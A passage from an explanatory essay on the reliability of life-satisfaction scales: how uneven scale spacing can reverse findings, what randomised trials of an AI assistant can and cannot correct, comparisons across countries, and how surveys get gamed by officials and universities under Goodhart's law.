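e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

As c grows, the term with σ² dominates, so the group with the wider spread eventually comes out ahead. To favour the group with the narrower spread, replace x with −e^(−cx) instead. The new average is:

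−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

This falls as the spread grows. So one of the two relabellings will reverse any ranking unless the spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens in large samples. The result holds even if everyone uses the scale the same way.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2016 draft) gives an example with two groups. In group A, 20% of people are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy. In group B the figures are 28%, 53% and 19%, so group B looks better off. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, group B has a higher average than group A (0.60 against 0.50) but also a larger standard deviation (0.68 against 0.59). The −e^(−cx) relabelling gives group A the higher average once c exceeds about 1.75. Happiness in group B would then be about as lopsided as American incomes, but with the long tail at the bottom. Happiness may not be distributed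 this way, but the possibility isn't absurd.

Bond and Lang (2018), in the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, applied this method to nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, children, disability and the Easterlin paradox. They could reverse all nine, though some reversals were weak. In the American data, average happiness fell slightly as incomes rose. Relabelling with c at about 0.68 was enough to remove that relationship, but c had to reach 2.25 before happiness rose significantly with incomes.

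### How uneven is the scale?

Bond and Lang's mathematics is sound, but it shows only that a reversing scale exists, not that anybody uses one. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, therefore asked how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn a result, and how uneven they really are. (This is the same Caspar Kaiser who reviewed the work on calibration questions.) They measure unevenness with a number called C:

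C = standard deviation of the step sizes / largest standard deviation they could have

C is 0 if all the steps are equal. It is 1 if a single step covers the whole scale, for example if answers from 0 to 6 all mean one thing and answers from 7 to 10 all mean another.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the square root has a C of about 0.25, but version A can beat version B at a much lower C. Version A wins if each step between 2 and 5 is more than a third larger than each step between 5 and 9, and the least uneven scale on which the two versions tie has a C of 0.04.

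To find out how people space the steps, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in the UK and the US in April 2026. Respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then arranged a movable marker for each number along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed when they answered. The markers started in random positions so that the screen would not suggest equal steps. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17 after corrections. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

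People may not know how they used a scale a minute ago, and some may have said "equal" because it sounds sensible. Some of the other methods do not depend on this kind of introspection. In one, researchers told a random group of respondents to treat the scale as linear and compared their answers with everyone else's. In another, people rated their height or weight from 0 to 10 and then gave the real figure. These methods and a third, in which people stated the size of each step directly, produced values of C between 0.12 and 0.24. The agreement is reassuring, but all of these methods assume that one difference in satisfaction can be larger than another. Someone who believes that satisfaction levels can only be ranked would not accept any of them as evidence.

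Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran 1,610 regressions from 73 wellbeing papers in leading economics journals, which gave them 28,522 estimates. They treated a C of 0.15 to 0.20 as plausible. About 25% of the estimates could change sign on a scale that uneven, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed.

The 25% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because about 81% of the estimates were for background variables that the original papers did not print. Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions relied on, almost none that were significant at the 5% level could change sign under plausible spacing. Estimates from natural experiments and randomised trials were also harder to reverse. However, about 85% of the key estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their statistical significance under plausible spacing, while those with p-values below 0.001 hardly ever did, whatever the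 spacing. A company that launches every update that just passes the 5% test should therefore worry about uneven spacing between scale points as well as chance.

### Trade-offs are less stable than signs

A company usually wants to know how large an effect is as well as whether it is positive or negative. It may have to decide whether a reduction in loneliness is worth some loss of skill, which requires comparing the sizes of the two effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such comparisons were far less stable than the signs of effects.

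The main example is unemployment and income. Dividing the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of income shows how much extra income would make up for being out of work. In American survey data with over 1.2 million respondents, the figure is about $226,000 a year for someone on the median income of $54,000, if the steps on the scale are equal. With a C of up to 0.2, it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Across the published studies that included both variables, the average ratio of the two effects ranged from about −2 to −5 under plausible spacing.

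Uneven steps between scores can change how unemployment compares with income because the two affect life satisfaction at different points on the scale. If unemployment mostly moves people between 3 and 6 while income mostly moves them between 6 and 8, larger steps at the bottom make unemployment look worse and income look less important. The UK Treasury's income-based value for a WELLBY also depends on how much income changes life satisfaction, so uneven steps add to the doubts about that value.

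Life satisfaction results are no more sensitive to the spacing between scale points than results for other things people measure with rating scales. In the five leading economics journals, about 41% of wellbeing estimates could change sign if any spacing were allowed, compared with 58% for trust and 56% for attitudes to risk. The star ratings that companies already collect presumably have the same weakness.

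### What randomisation does and doesn't fix

When a company assigns users to two versions at random, both groups should contain the same mix of shifters and stretchers. Shifters add the same amount to each group's average, so their effect disappears when the company compares the two. Stretchers still affect the comparison because they multiply any gain they report.

Suppose an update raises two users' satisfaction by one point each. The first has a stretcher of 0.5 and reports a gain of 0.5, while the second has a stretcher of 1.2 and reports a gain of 1.2. A system that maximises the total of users' reports will give the second user's gain 2.4 times as much weight, though nobody at the company decided that this user mattered more. It would choose a half-point gain for the second user (0.6 in the reports) over a full-point gain for the first (0.5). It would even make the first user two points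 worse off to make the second one point better off, because the total of the reports would still rise by 0.2.

In a trial with many users, the average stretcher is 1, so:

average reported gain = average real gain + covariance of stretcher and real gain

If people with wide and narrow scales benefit equally, the covariance is zero and the company can ignore the stretchers. But suppose an update raises satisfaction by 0.05 points on average, and individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.5. Stretchers in the American sample had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If people with wide scales tended to gain less, with a correlation of −0.33, the covariance would be −0.33 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about −0.05. The reported gain would then be about zero, even though users were better off on average.

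Nobody has measured this correlation for an AI product, and it may well be close to zero. One reason to check is that unemployed people in Benjamin and colleagues' sample had stretchers about 0.13 higher than otherwise similar people, and an assistant that helps with job applications would benefit them more than most.

Stretchers matter less when a system can adapt to each user separately. If a reply affects only one person, the best choice for that person is the same whether their stretcher is 0.5 or 1.2. Stretchers become a problem when one version has to serve everyone, or when the company has a limited budget and must decide whose experience to improve.

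Randomisation also can't correct for changes in scale use that the product itself causes.

### Which remedy for which problem

Medians help when the steps between answers are uneven. If everyone uses the scale in the same way, the group with the higher median will still have the higher median however the answers are renumbered, as long as their order stays the same. But medians are crude on a scale with only eleven possible answers. If the median user answers 7 under both versions, the company will see no difference even if thousands of people have moved from 3 to 4. A small shift in answers can also change the median a lot. If 51% of version B's users answered 9 and 49% answered 2, its median would be 9, but if the percentages were reversed, it would be 2.

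A better check is to compare, for every number on the scale, the share of users at or below it under each version. If the new version has a smaller share at every point from 0 to 9, it has the higher average however uneven the steps are. Version B has more users at or below 2 than version A (50% against none) but fewer at or below 5 (50% against 100%), so which version has the higher average depends on the spacing. The company could then calculate the smallest C that reverses the result, which Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that researchers report routinely. If it is 0.04, the company should not claim that either version is better for users overall, but if it is 0.5, uneven steps are not a serious worry.

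Measuring changes within the same person helps with shifters, because a habit of answering high affects both answers and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This is most useful without random assignment, for example when a company compares people who chose to subscribe with people who didn't. But it is only a partial remedy. When 2,472 of the American respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, only about 55% of the variation in shifters had persisted. The figure for stretchers was 89%, but subtraction does not remove a stretcher, because someone who exaggerates every rise and fall will exaggerate the change too.

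If a company with many ratings from each user divided each person's changes by how much their ratings usually vary, to correct for users who exaggerate, it would also wrongly shrink the real changes of users whose lives are turbulent. A user whose ratings swing between 3 and 9 because of an illness would look the same as one whose ratings swing that much because they exaggerate.

Calibration questions can distinguish those two users, at least on average across many people like them. They are worth asking when a company compares groups that it did not assign at random, or when it suspects that people with wide scales benefit more or less than others. Estimating a shifter and a stretcher takes at least two questions. The company would only need to ask a random sample from each group to correct an average.

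Calibration questions could also show whether a product has changed how people use the scale. If users of a new version rate the same grey circles higher after six months than the control group does, their general scale use has probably changed, and the company should not assume that a rise in their life satisfaction scores means they are more satisfied. Similar circle ratings in the two groups would not rule out a change, because a chatbot that talks to people about their lives every evening may change how they rate a life without changing how they rate circles. Vignettes are a closer test because they describe lives, but the same conversations could also change how much sympathy users have for an invented man with few friends and a bad back.

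## Can scores be compared across countries and languages?

Most of the evidence on scale use so far compared people who speak the same language. A company with users worldwide also has to compare people who answer in different languages, as the World Happiness Report does when it ranks countries. In the 2026 edition, Finland came first for the ninth year in a row with an average of 7.76 out of 10, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. A country's rank can depend heavily on the survey and question used. Researchers get much more consistent results when they study what correlates with high or low satisfaction within each country.

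### Why averages differ

Suppose people in one country rate their lives at 7.5 on average and people in another at 6.5. There are four possible reasons for the gap, and several may apply at once:

- People in the first country may have better lives, for example because they are healthier or less lonely.
- The translated questions may not mean quite the same thing, as happened with the European question about worthwhile activities.
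- People may have different response habits. They may avoid the ends of a scale, agree with whatever a question seems to suggest, or think it immodest to claim a very good life.
- People may have different ideas of a good life. Someone who values family harmony above personal happiness may judge the same life differently.

Exton, Smith and Vandendriessche (2015), in *Comparing Happiness across the World*, distinguish cultural bias, which is measurement error, from cultural impact, which is a real effect of culture on how people experience their lives. If a tradition of long family meals makes people less lonely, their higher scores are accurate.

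Careful translation can reduce one of these problems. The Global Flourishing Study surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries, mostly in 2023. According to *Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries*, the study's teams translated the questions, reviewed the translations, settled disagreements, tested the translations on people and documented the process. This should catch outright mistakes, but some languages may have no exact equivalent of "satisfied".

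### Three levels of measurement invariance

Statisticians can detect some of these problems if a survey asks several questions about the same thing. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. To test this, they usually assume that each answer follows a formula:

answer = intercept + loading × satisfaction + error

The loading is how many points the answer rises when satisfaction rises by one point, and the intercept is the answer expected when satisfaction is zero. They resemble the stretcher and the shifter, but they describe how a whole group answers one question.

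| Level | What has to be the same in both countries | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure: the same questions belong together | Whether the concept exists in both countries, but no numbers |
| Metric | Structure and loadings | Effects, such as how much unemployment lowers satisfaction |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts | Averages |

The widely used Satisfaction With Life Scale has five statements, one of which is that the respondent would change almost nothing if they could live their life over. Suppose people in two countries are equally satisfied, but agreeing with that statement sounds arrogant in one of them, so people there rate it a point lower. Their average over the five statements will be 0.2 points lower. Researchers can spot the problem because the two countries' scores differ on only one statement.

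If modesty lowered a country's answers to all five questions on a satisfaction scale by a point, the test for scalar invariance could not detect it, because the result would look exactly like lower satisfaction. A scale can therefore pass the test and still give misleading averages. The test also can't be applied to a single question, such as the standard one about life satisfaction, because there is nothing to compare it with.

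The Satisfaction With Life Scale often fails even this imperfect test. In a 2017 review, Emerson and colleagues found that the scale's average scores were comparable between men and women, but not between age groups or cultures.

### Are Danes more satisfied than Italians?

Researchers can also look for response habits using vignettes, because people in every country rate the same invented lives. *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. More than 90% of Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with just over 60% of Italians.

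Respondents also rated John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems and little spare money, and Carry, a 72-year-old widow with arthritis, her own house and many friends. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry would be satisfied or very satisfied, but fewer than 40% of the French did. More than 20% of Danes said the same of John, compared with fewer than 10% of Italians.

The team used these ratings to estimate how good a life has to be before people in each country call it satisfying, then corrected for the differences. Before the correction, Danes were the most satisfied and Italians the least, even after adjustment for things like income, health and family ties. After it, the difference between Danes and Italians disappeared, and the Netherlands ranked first and the Czech Republic last. If everyone had applied the Danes' standard, over 95% of respondents in every country would have said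 they were satisfied.

The team checked whether people in different countries imagined the same John and Carry by looking at how respondents ranked them. In every country, at least 89% ranked Carry as more satisfied than John. This is weak evidence, because a Dane and an Italian can agree on that ranking and still imagine quite different lives for her. The team also checked whether respondents who resembled John rated him as they rated themselves. The correlation between the two ratings rose from 0.09 to 0.80 as the resemblance became closer, but very few people resembled him closely, and the correlation could be high even if they all rated him one step below themselves.

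Angelini and colleagues also point out that the corrected ranking is closer to the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (the rank correlation is 0.90, compared with 0.58 before the correction). This supports the correction only if satisfaction should follow those three things, and governments began asking about satisfaction partly because it might not. Still, the vignette ratings make it hard to believe that the whole gap between Danes and Italians was real.

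### Habits with numbers

People may learn at school what counts as a good score. Marquez-Padilla and Alvarez (2018), in *Grading happiness*, found that countries where pupils need a higher mark to pass tend to report higher life satisfaction. A 6 out of 10 may seem like a failure to someone who needed a 7 to pass, but a comfortable pass to someone who needed a 5. The pass mark itself is unlikely to make adults happier, so the link probably reflects how people read the scale. But this is a correlation between countries, and some older habit of grading generously could explain both the pass marks and the wellbeing scores.

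In some countries people also favour particular numbers. More people answer 10 than 9, for example, a pattern that stands out in Latin America and the Middle East. Brulé and Veenhoven (2016) concluded that this pattern is partly cultural. Barrington-Leigh's *The econometrics of happiness* (2024) describes a related habit of using only a few points on the scale, such as the bottom, the middle and the top, which is especially common among people with little education.

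This kind of rounding can greatly exaggerate a difference. If people answer only 0, 5 or 10, someone whose satisfaction is 7 will say 5 and someone whose satisfaction is 8 will say 10, so a one-point difference becomes five points. In *Cross-national differences in happiness*, Veenhoven argues that countries can be compared because much of the bias in people's answers is random, but rounding would be systematic if it were much more common in one country than another.

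### Does everyone want a ten?

Even people who use numbers the same way may disagree about what the best life is. The wording of a question can make this worse by bringing one idea of a good life to mind. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, gave each of 1,581 British adults one of five wordings of the ladder question and asked them to describe what the top of the scale meant. With the original wording, 17% of the words they used were about power or money. This fell to 11% when the question left out the ladder, and to 7% when it also left out "bottom" and "top". When the top of the scale stood for "the most harmonious life", the share was about 5%, and people wrote more about relationships.

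The researchers tested the original wording and the version without a ladder in one session, and the other three wordings a month later, so only comparisons within a session are strictly randomised. Under every wording, most of the words participants used had nothing to do with power or money. The study can't show how people outside Britain understand the ladder. But if the ladder has a similar effect elsewhere, the World Happiness Report's question may favour rich countries more than a question about harmony would.

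People differ on whether they want to be at the top of the scale. Nilsson and colleagues asked respondents which step they would prefer, and the average was 8.4 with the ladder and 8.9 without it. In a 2020 study of 13,000 people in 49 countries, 97% wanted to be at least a little happy, but only 15% chose the maximum as their ideal, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) analysed the life satisfaction that people in 61 countries considered ideal. They concluded that maximising happiness is mainly a goal in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. Elsewhere, people may care as much about meaning, spirituality or harmony, and not only as a means to happiness.

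Some of this may again reflect how people use the scale, because people who avoid extreme answers will also avoid them when describing their ideal life. But if someone's ideal really is an 8, a company that tries to move them from 8 to 9 is pursuing something they don't want.

One response is to ask about more than satisfaction. *Globally inclusive measures of subjective well-being* (Smith, Frieling and colleagues, 2025), a review for the OECD, found four aspects of wellbeing that existing surveys do not capture well, which are calm positive feelings, feelings that arise in relationships, social wellbeing and relational wellbeing. It also found little evidence so far that most of the available questions about these aspects are reliable and measure what they should. A company that added these questions to its surveys would cover more of what people value but would be less sure what the answers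 meant.

### How stable are the rankings?

If national averages mainly reflected how people's lives were going, different surveys should rank countries in roughly the same order. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2025) compares rankings from the Gallup World Poll, the World Values Survey and the Global Flourishing Study. The table gives the correlation between each pair of rankings and the share of countries whose positions differed by more than a quarter of the list.

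| Rankings compared | Correlation | Countries that moved a long way |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup satisfaction and Gallup ladder | 0.92 | 6% |
| Gallup ladder and Flourishing ladder | 0.80 | 14% |
| World Values satisfaction and Flourishing ladder | 0.75 | 19% |
| World Values satisfaction and Gallup satisfaction | 0.69 | 28% |
| Flourishing satisfaction and Flourishing ladder | 0.59 | 27% |
| World Values satisfaction and Flourishing satisfaction | 0.56 | 24% |

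Neither translation nor the choice of question can explain this pattern alone. The World Values Survey's satisfaction ranking is closer to the ranking from the Flourishing Study's ladder question than to the one from its satisfaction question. The Nordic countries lead the World Happiness Report but not the World Values Survey. African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in the Gallup poll, although both asked about life satisfaction in almost the same words.

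In the Flourishing Study, Egypt ranked near the top for satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder, with averages 2.7 points apart. Egyptians' most common satisfaction score was 10, whichever step of the ladder they chose. In Tanzania, people who put themselves on the lowest step most often gave a 0 for satisfaction, but nearly half as many gave a 10. These answers are hard to reconcile with any consistent way of judging a life, and some respondents may have answered almost at random.

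The Flourishing Study's combined country scores depend on what goes into them. Its researchers wrote in the Star Tribune that they also combined health, happiness, meaning, character, relationships and prosperity into one score per country, which gave different results. Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which helps run the study, accepts that some criticism of mode effects is reasonable. Mode effects are differences between what people tell an interviewer and what they enter in a form.

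National averages probably still contain useful information. Each country's position in the Gallup poll is stable from year to year, so the averages are not mostly noise. Exton, Smith and Vandendriessche analysed Gallup data from over 150 countries and found that life circumstances explained the overall pattern well. They then used cultural values, people's general outlook on life and the experiences of migrants to study the variation that circumstances did not explain. Culture may account for about 20% of that remainder. If circumstances explained four fifths of the differences between countries, for example, culture would explain only about 4% of the total. *Exploring Determinants of Subjective Wellbeing in OECD Countries*, an OECD working paper based on the World Values Survey, also concluded that cultural differences were not major drivers of differences in life satisfaction.

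The migrant evidence compares people who live in the same country but grew up in different ones. In *The Impact of Culture on Well-Being*, Hajdu and Hajdu did this with five rounds of a European survey to separate the effect of culture from that of institutions and the economy. But migrants bring with them both their way of living and their way of answering survey questions, so a difference in scores between two groups of migrants could be either a real effect of culture on wellbeing or a bias in how they answer.

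These results are compatible with the unstable rankings. Culture can have a small effect on average and still move a few countries far up or down the list. A study that uses only one survey also can't detect problems that appear when researchers use the same question in another survey. It seems reasonable to believe that Finns are more satisfied than people in a country at war, but not to read much into a gap of a few tenths of a point, or into Egypt's place on either list.

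Comparisons within countries are more reliable. Barrington-Leigh estimated how 15 characteristics, such as income, marriage and unemployment, related to answers to each of the Flourishing Study's two questions in 22 countries. The 330 pairs of estimates mostly agreed closely, even in Egypt. Unemployment was associated with much lower scores in almost every country. However, the same people answered both questions, so a habit in how they answer could distort both estimates in the same way. For example, if less educated people round their answers more, the estimated effect of education could be wrong for both questions.

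### When the mix of users changes

Suppose a company's AI assistant has users in two countries. Users in country A rate their lives at 6.5 on average and users in country B at 7.5. At first, 20% of users live in B, so the overall average is:

0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 6.7

A year later, the assistant has become popular in B, which now has 50% of users. The overall average has risen by 0.3 points to 7.0, though nobody is better off. If the company had 10 million users and treated this as a real gain lasting a year, it would claim 3 million WELLBYs, worth £39 billion at the UK Treasury's standard value. Even if users had become less satisfied, and the average in each country had fallen by 0.1, the overall average would still have risen to 6.9.

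The remedy is to measure the change within each country and combine the changes using fixed weights:

overall change = A's weight × change in A + B's weight × change in B

In the original example both changes are zero, so the overall change is zero whatever the weights. Measuring change within each country also removes any constant difference in translation or response habits. It does not correct for a changing mix of users inside a country. If the assistant spreads from students to pensioners in A, the average there may change for that reason alone, so the company still needs a randomised trial or a survey that follows the same people.

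The choice of weights also matters when an update helps one country and harms the other. Suppose it raises satisfaction by 0.1 points in A and lowers it by 0.2 in B. The overall score rises by 0.04 points if A has 80% of the weight and B has 20%, but falls by 0.05 if the weights are equal.

Adding up changes across countries also requires equal loadings. Otherwise the total gives more weight to countries where people use more of the scale, just as it gives more weight to individual users with large stretchers. A randomised trial within one country can show which version is better there without comparing loadings or intercepts between countries.

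Comparing only within countries discards the gap between 6.5 and 7.5, which may be real. If people in A are poorer and lonelier, they may need the company's help more, and readers will not see this in a report that shows only changes.

### One product in many languages

Copying the wording of a national survey helps a company compare its users with a country's general population, but Barrington-Leigh's results suggest that it is not enough. African averages can differ by 1.8 points between two professional surveys with nearly the same question, so a company should not conclude much from finding that its Kenyan users score a point above the national average. Comparing trends is safer, because each survey tends to be consistent with itself over time.

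Using the same threshold for everyone causes a different problem. Suppose the assistant offers extra support to anyone who rates their life below 5. If answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, it will offer support to about 23% of users in A and 11% in B. Offering support to more people in A is right if they really are less satisfied, but if the gap between the countries is only a response habit, the company is treating equally satisfied people differently.

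The company could instead offer support to the lowest tenth in each country, which would put the threshold at about 3.9 in A and 4.9 in B. A user who answers 4.5 would then get support in B but not in A. That is fair if people in the two countries only use the scale differently, but if people in A really are worse off, it withholds help from them. To investigate, the company could interview users just above and below the threshold in each language. It could also check whether a low score predicts later events, such as leaving a job, though people also leave jobs more readily in some countries than in others.

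An AI model that estimates users' satisfaction, rather than asking them, could get the broad pattern right and still be bad at finding people in trouble. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), which uses World Values Survey data on 93,901 people in 66 countries, reports that language models greatly understate the spread of wellbeing while largely preserving how it varies with social and economic position. If a model halved every distance from an average of 7, someone who would have answered 3 would be estimated at 5, and a threshold of "below 5" would miss them.

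The product may also work better in some languages than in others, even though the same model serves them all. An update could make the assistant more helpful in English and worse in Swahili, and if most users write in English, the overall average would hide the harm. A company can run a separate trial in each language, but detecting an effect of 0.05 points takes 25,000 people in each of two groups, so trials in 40 languages would need 2 million people. In a language with 20,000 users, even a trial that included all of them could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 points or more.

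## What happens to a public measure when someone is rewarded for raising it?

People who gain by raising a score may do so by improving lives, but it is often easier to change how the survey works or concentrate on whatever it covers. Careful translation and large samples don't prevent this. Universities and hospitals are familiar with the problem because satisfaction scores can affect their reputations and their staff's pay and promotion.

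### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a broader law in the same decade. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he argued, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor.

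Suppose a city runs day centres for older people and surveys their visitors every year. At first nothing depends on the results. Centres with better food and more company get higher ratings, so the ratings are a fair guide to which centres are good. Then the city starts paying managers a bonus for higher ratings. A manager could hire a better cook, which would raise both visitors' satisfaction and their ratings by 0.1 points. Or she could hold the survey straight after the Christmas party, which costs nothing and raises the ratings by 0.3 points. If every manager does this, ratings will rise while the food stays the same. Raising a measure without improving what it is supposed to measure is called gaming.

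Both laws describe tendencies that have exceptions. For example, if hiring the cook were the cheapest way to raise the ratings, the bonus would work as the city intended.

### Why governments might manipulate a happiness score

*The use of happiness research for public policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2012) assumes that politicians are as self-interested as everyone else and want to win the next election, whereas proposals to maximise national happiness usually assume that politicians want people to be happy. If voters judge a government by a happiness index, the government gains from a higher index whether or not anyone is happier. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) concludes that nobody can trust such an index once it has become the goal of policy.

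A wellbeing score is especially easy to manipulate because nobody can check it against an independent source. If a government overstates its exports, other countries have their own records of what they bought, but if it deletes some low satisfaction ratings, there is no other record of how satisfied those people were.

The table lists ways in which a government could make its score misleading, and how outsiders might notice.

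| Route | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the questionnaire | Ask about life satisfaction after pleasant questions instead of unpleasant ones | Give a random half of respondents the old version |
| Change who answers | Leave out prisoners, or chase up non-respondents only in prosperous areas | Compare each year's sample with the population |
| Change the timing | Move the survey to the summer holidays | Compare the same months each year |
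| Press people to answer favourably | Warn residents that a low score will harm their town | Let respondents complain to an outside body |
| Switch to a kinder indicator | Replace life satisfaction with a measure of mood that is rising | Keep publishing the old indicator |
| Neglect what nobody measures | Cut services for people whom the survey misses | Track other outcomes, such as health |

Even a small change to the sample can matter. Suppose 2% of a country's adults rate their lives at 4 on average and the other 98% rate theirs at 7.5. The national average is 7.43, but a government that stopped surveying the 2% would report 7.5. In a country with 50 million adults, that would look like a gain of 3.5 million WELLBYs a year, worth £45.5 billion at the UK Treasury's standard value. Leaving people out is not necessarily manipulation. The ONS survey misses people in prisons and care homes,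 but this should have little effect on the trend as long as it misses them every year.

Governments have adjusted other statistics in their own favour. In the 1980s the British government based its headline unemployment figure on the number of people claiming benefits, so any reform that restricted benefits also reduced official unemployment. According to a 1994 analysis that Frey and Stutzer quote, all but one of the changes pushed the figure down. Ministers may have wanted to save money as well as lower the figure. Some European governments used "creative accounting" to reduce their reported debts while trying to qualify for the planned monetary union.

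None of these examples involves a wellbeing score. Governments have had little reason to manipulate one because little has depended on it, even in the UK and New Zealand. Frey and Stutzer's argument is therefore mainly a prediction about what would happen if more depended on these scores.

Frey and Gallus probably go too far in saying that a happiness index would become untrustworthy as soon as it became a goal. They recommend that governments keep using national income and the unemployment rate, although they believe governments manipulate those too. They would reply that those figures are less subjective. But if a somewhat distorted unemployment rate is still useful, a somewhat distorted happiness index might be as well.

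### Would people answer honestly?

Citizens might also distort the index. Frey and Gallus expect a left-wing voter under a right-wing government to understate her happiness in protest, and the government's supporters to overstate theirs. Suppose that 40% of people oppose the government and subtract a point from their rating, while 35% support it and add a point. The average will be 0.05 points too low. If the opposition wins the next election and the two groups swap roles, the average will be 0.05 points too high, a rise of 0.1 points even though nobody's life has changed.

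Frey and Gallus offer no evidence that people lie in this way, and one person has almost no influence on a national survey. If one of 300,000 respondents answers 0 instead of 7, the average falls by about 0.00002 points. But respondents also lose nothing by lying, so some might do it just to make a point.

The temptation to misreport is greater when someone's own money depends on their answer. Frey and Stutzer imagine courts that pay accident victims less if they adapt quickly, which would give every victim a reason to claim they were still miserable. Frey and Stutzer also expect people to understate their satisfaction if the government sends more money to unhappy regions. In a large region, though, this would make little difference unless many residents did it together.

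### How much a questionnaire can change the answers

Small changes to a survey can affect people's answers, as Gallup found by accident. In January 2008 it began interviewing 1,000 Americans a night and asking them to place themselves on the Cantril ladder. Because it was an election year, Gallup opened each interview with political questions, such as whom the respondent planned to vote for. In January 2009 it dropped these questions for a random half of respondents. Over the next three months, people who were still asked the political questions placed themselves about 0.6 steps lower on the ladder than people who weren't.

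This gap was about as large as the fall in the average over 2008, the year of the financial crisis. It was also almost as large as the effect of losing a job, so about three quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs for unemployment alone to lower the national average by as much.

The effect also lasted for part of the interview. About 16 questions later, people who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. When they were asked, later still, about their happiness and enjoyment the day before, their answers were no different from other people's.

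In April 2009 Gallup reduced the gap to less than 0.1 steps by asking people, between the political questions and the ladder, whether they were satisfied with their personal life. Gallup then worked with the economist Angus Deaton to correct the 2008 scores. They used people's answers to two later questions about living standards, among other things, to estimate where each person would have placed themselves on the ladder without the political questions. The correction raised the 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans whom Gallup classes as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. The correction is only about half the size of the gap in the 2009 experiment, so it is uncertain how far the political questions had lowered the original scores.

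Gallup says the broad trends stayed the same after the correction. But the original scores suggested that Americans had recovered from the financial crisis by the end of 2010, and part of that recovery came from dropping the political questions. With a correction for those questions, the average was still below its January 2008 level.

Gallup did not intend to change the scores, but an official could use the same effect deliberately. Suppose 2,000 people take part in a programme that achieves nothing. If they answer political questions before their first wellbeing survey but not before their second, their average could rise by 0.6 points. If officials assumed the rise would last a year, they would credit the programme with benefits of £15.6 million.

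### When students rate their own university

The National Student Survey asks final-year undergraduates across the UK to rate their courses, and newspapers use the results in league tables. In 2008 students at Kingston University recorded a psychology lecturer telling them that nobody would employ them if Kingston came bottom. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) reported that the lecturer advised anyone who thought something deserved a four out of five to "give it a five because that's what everybody else is doing". The lecturer was trying to cheat by asking for ratings that students did not believe. The vice-chancellor expressed regret, called it "an isolated incident" and promised an agreed script for staff (Kingston University, *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint*, 2008).

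Other universities applied gentler pressure. *Probe ordered into 'manipulation'* (Attwood, 2008) reports that London Metropolitan University's business school told staff to show students a slide asking them to "seriously reflect" on their answers, because these would affect the reputation of their university and their award. Without asking students to lie, the school reminded them that an honest low rating might make their own degrees less valuable. This gave them the same interest in a high score as their teachers.

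It is hard to tell how common such pressure was. Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) reports that England's university funding council had investigated 30 allegations in seven years, 18 of them since 2014. Six cases involved suspicions that staff had helped to fill in the survey. The council withheld the results of four courses. These numbers are small for a survey of hundreds of thousands of students, but the council knew only about reported cases, and it usually asked the university to investigate itself.

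The share of online respondents who gave the same answer to every question, usually a positive one, also rose from 1% in 2005 to 6.1% in 2014. Universities' enthusiastic promotion of the survey may have contributed, but some students may have been rushing to finish.

Students could also use the survey against their universities or the government. In 2017 the government began to use the scores in an assessment of teaching that it planned to link to tuition fees, and about 25 students' unions joined a boycott. Twelve universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, were missing from the main results because fewer than half of their final-year students had responded, according to Times Higher Education's *National Student Survey 2017* (2017). Frey and Stutzer had predicted similar strategic behaviour, but the students organised it openly and mostly refused to answer rather than lying. The national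 response rate fell only from 72% to 68%, so the boycott damaged comparisons involving those twelve universities far more than it damaged the overall average.

### When nobody cheats

A satisfaction score can reward the wrong behaviour even if every answer is honest. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses. Students in a course share the same syllabus and exams. In introductory calculus, the professors mark the exams jointly, so a generous professor cannot give their own students higher marks.

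Carrell and West compared calculus professors by their student ratings, how well their students did in calculus, and how well the same students did in later courses that required calculus. Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

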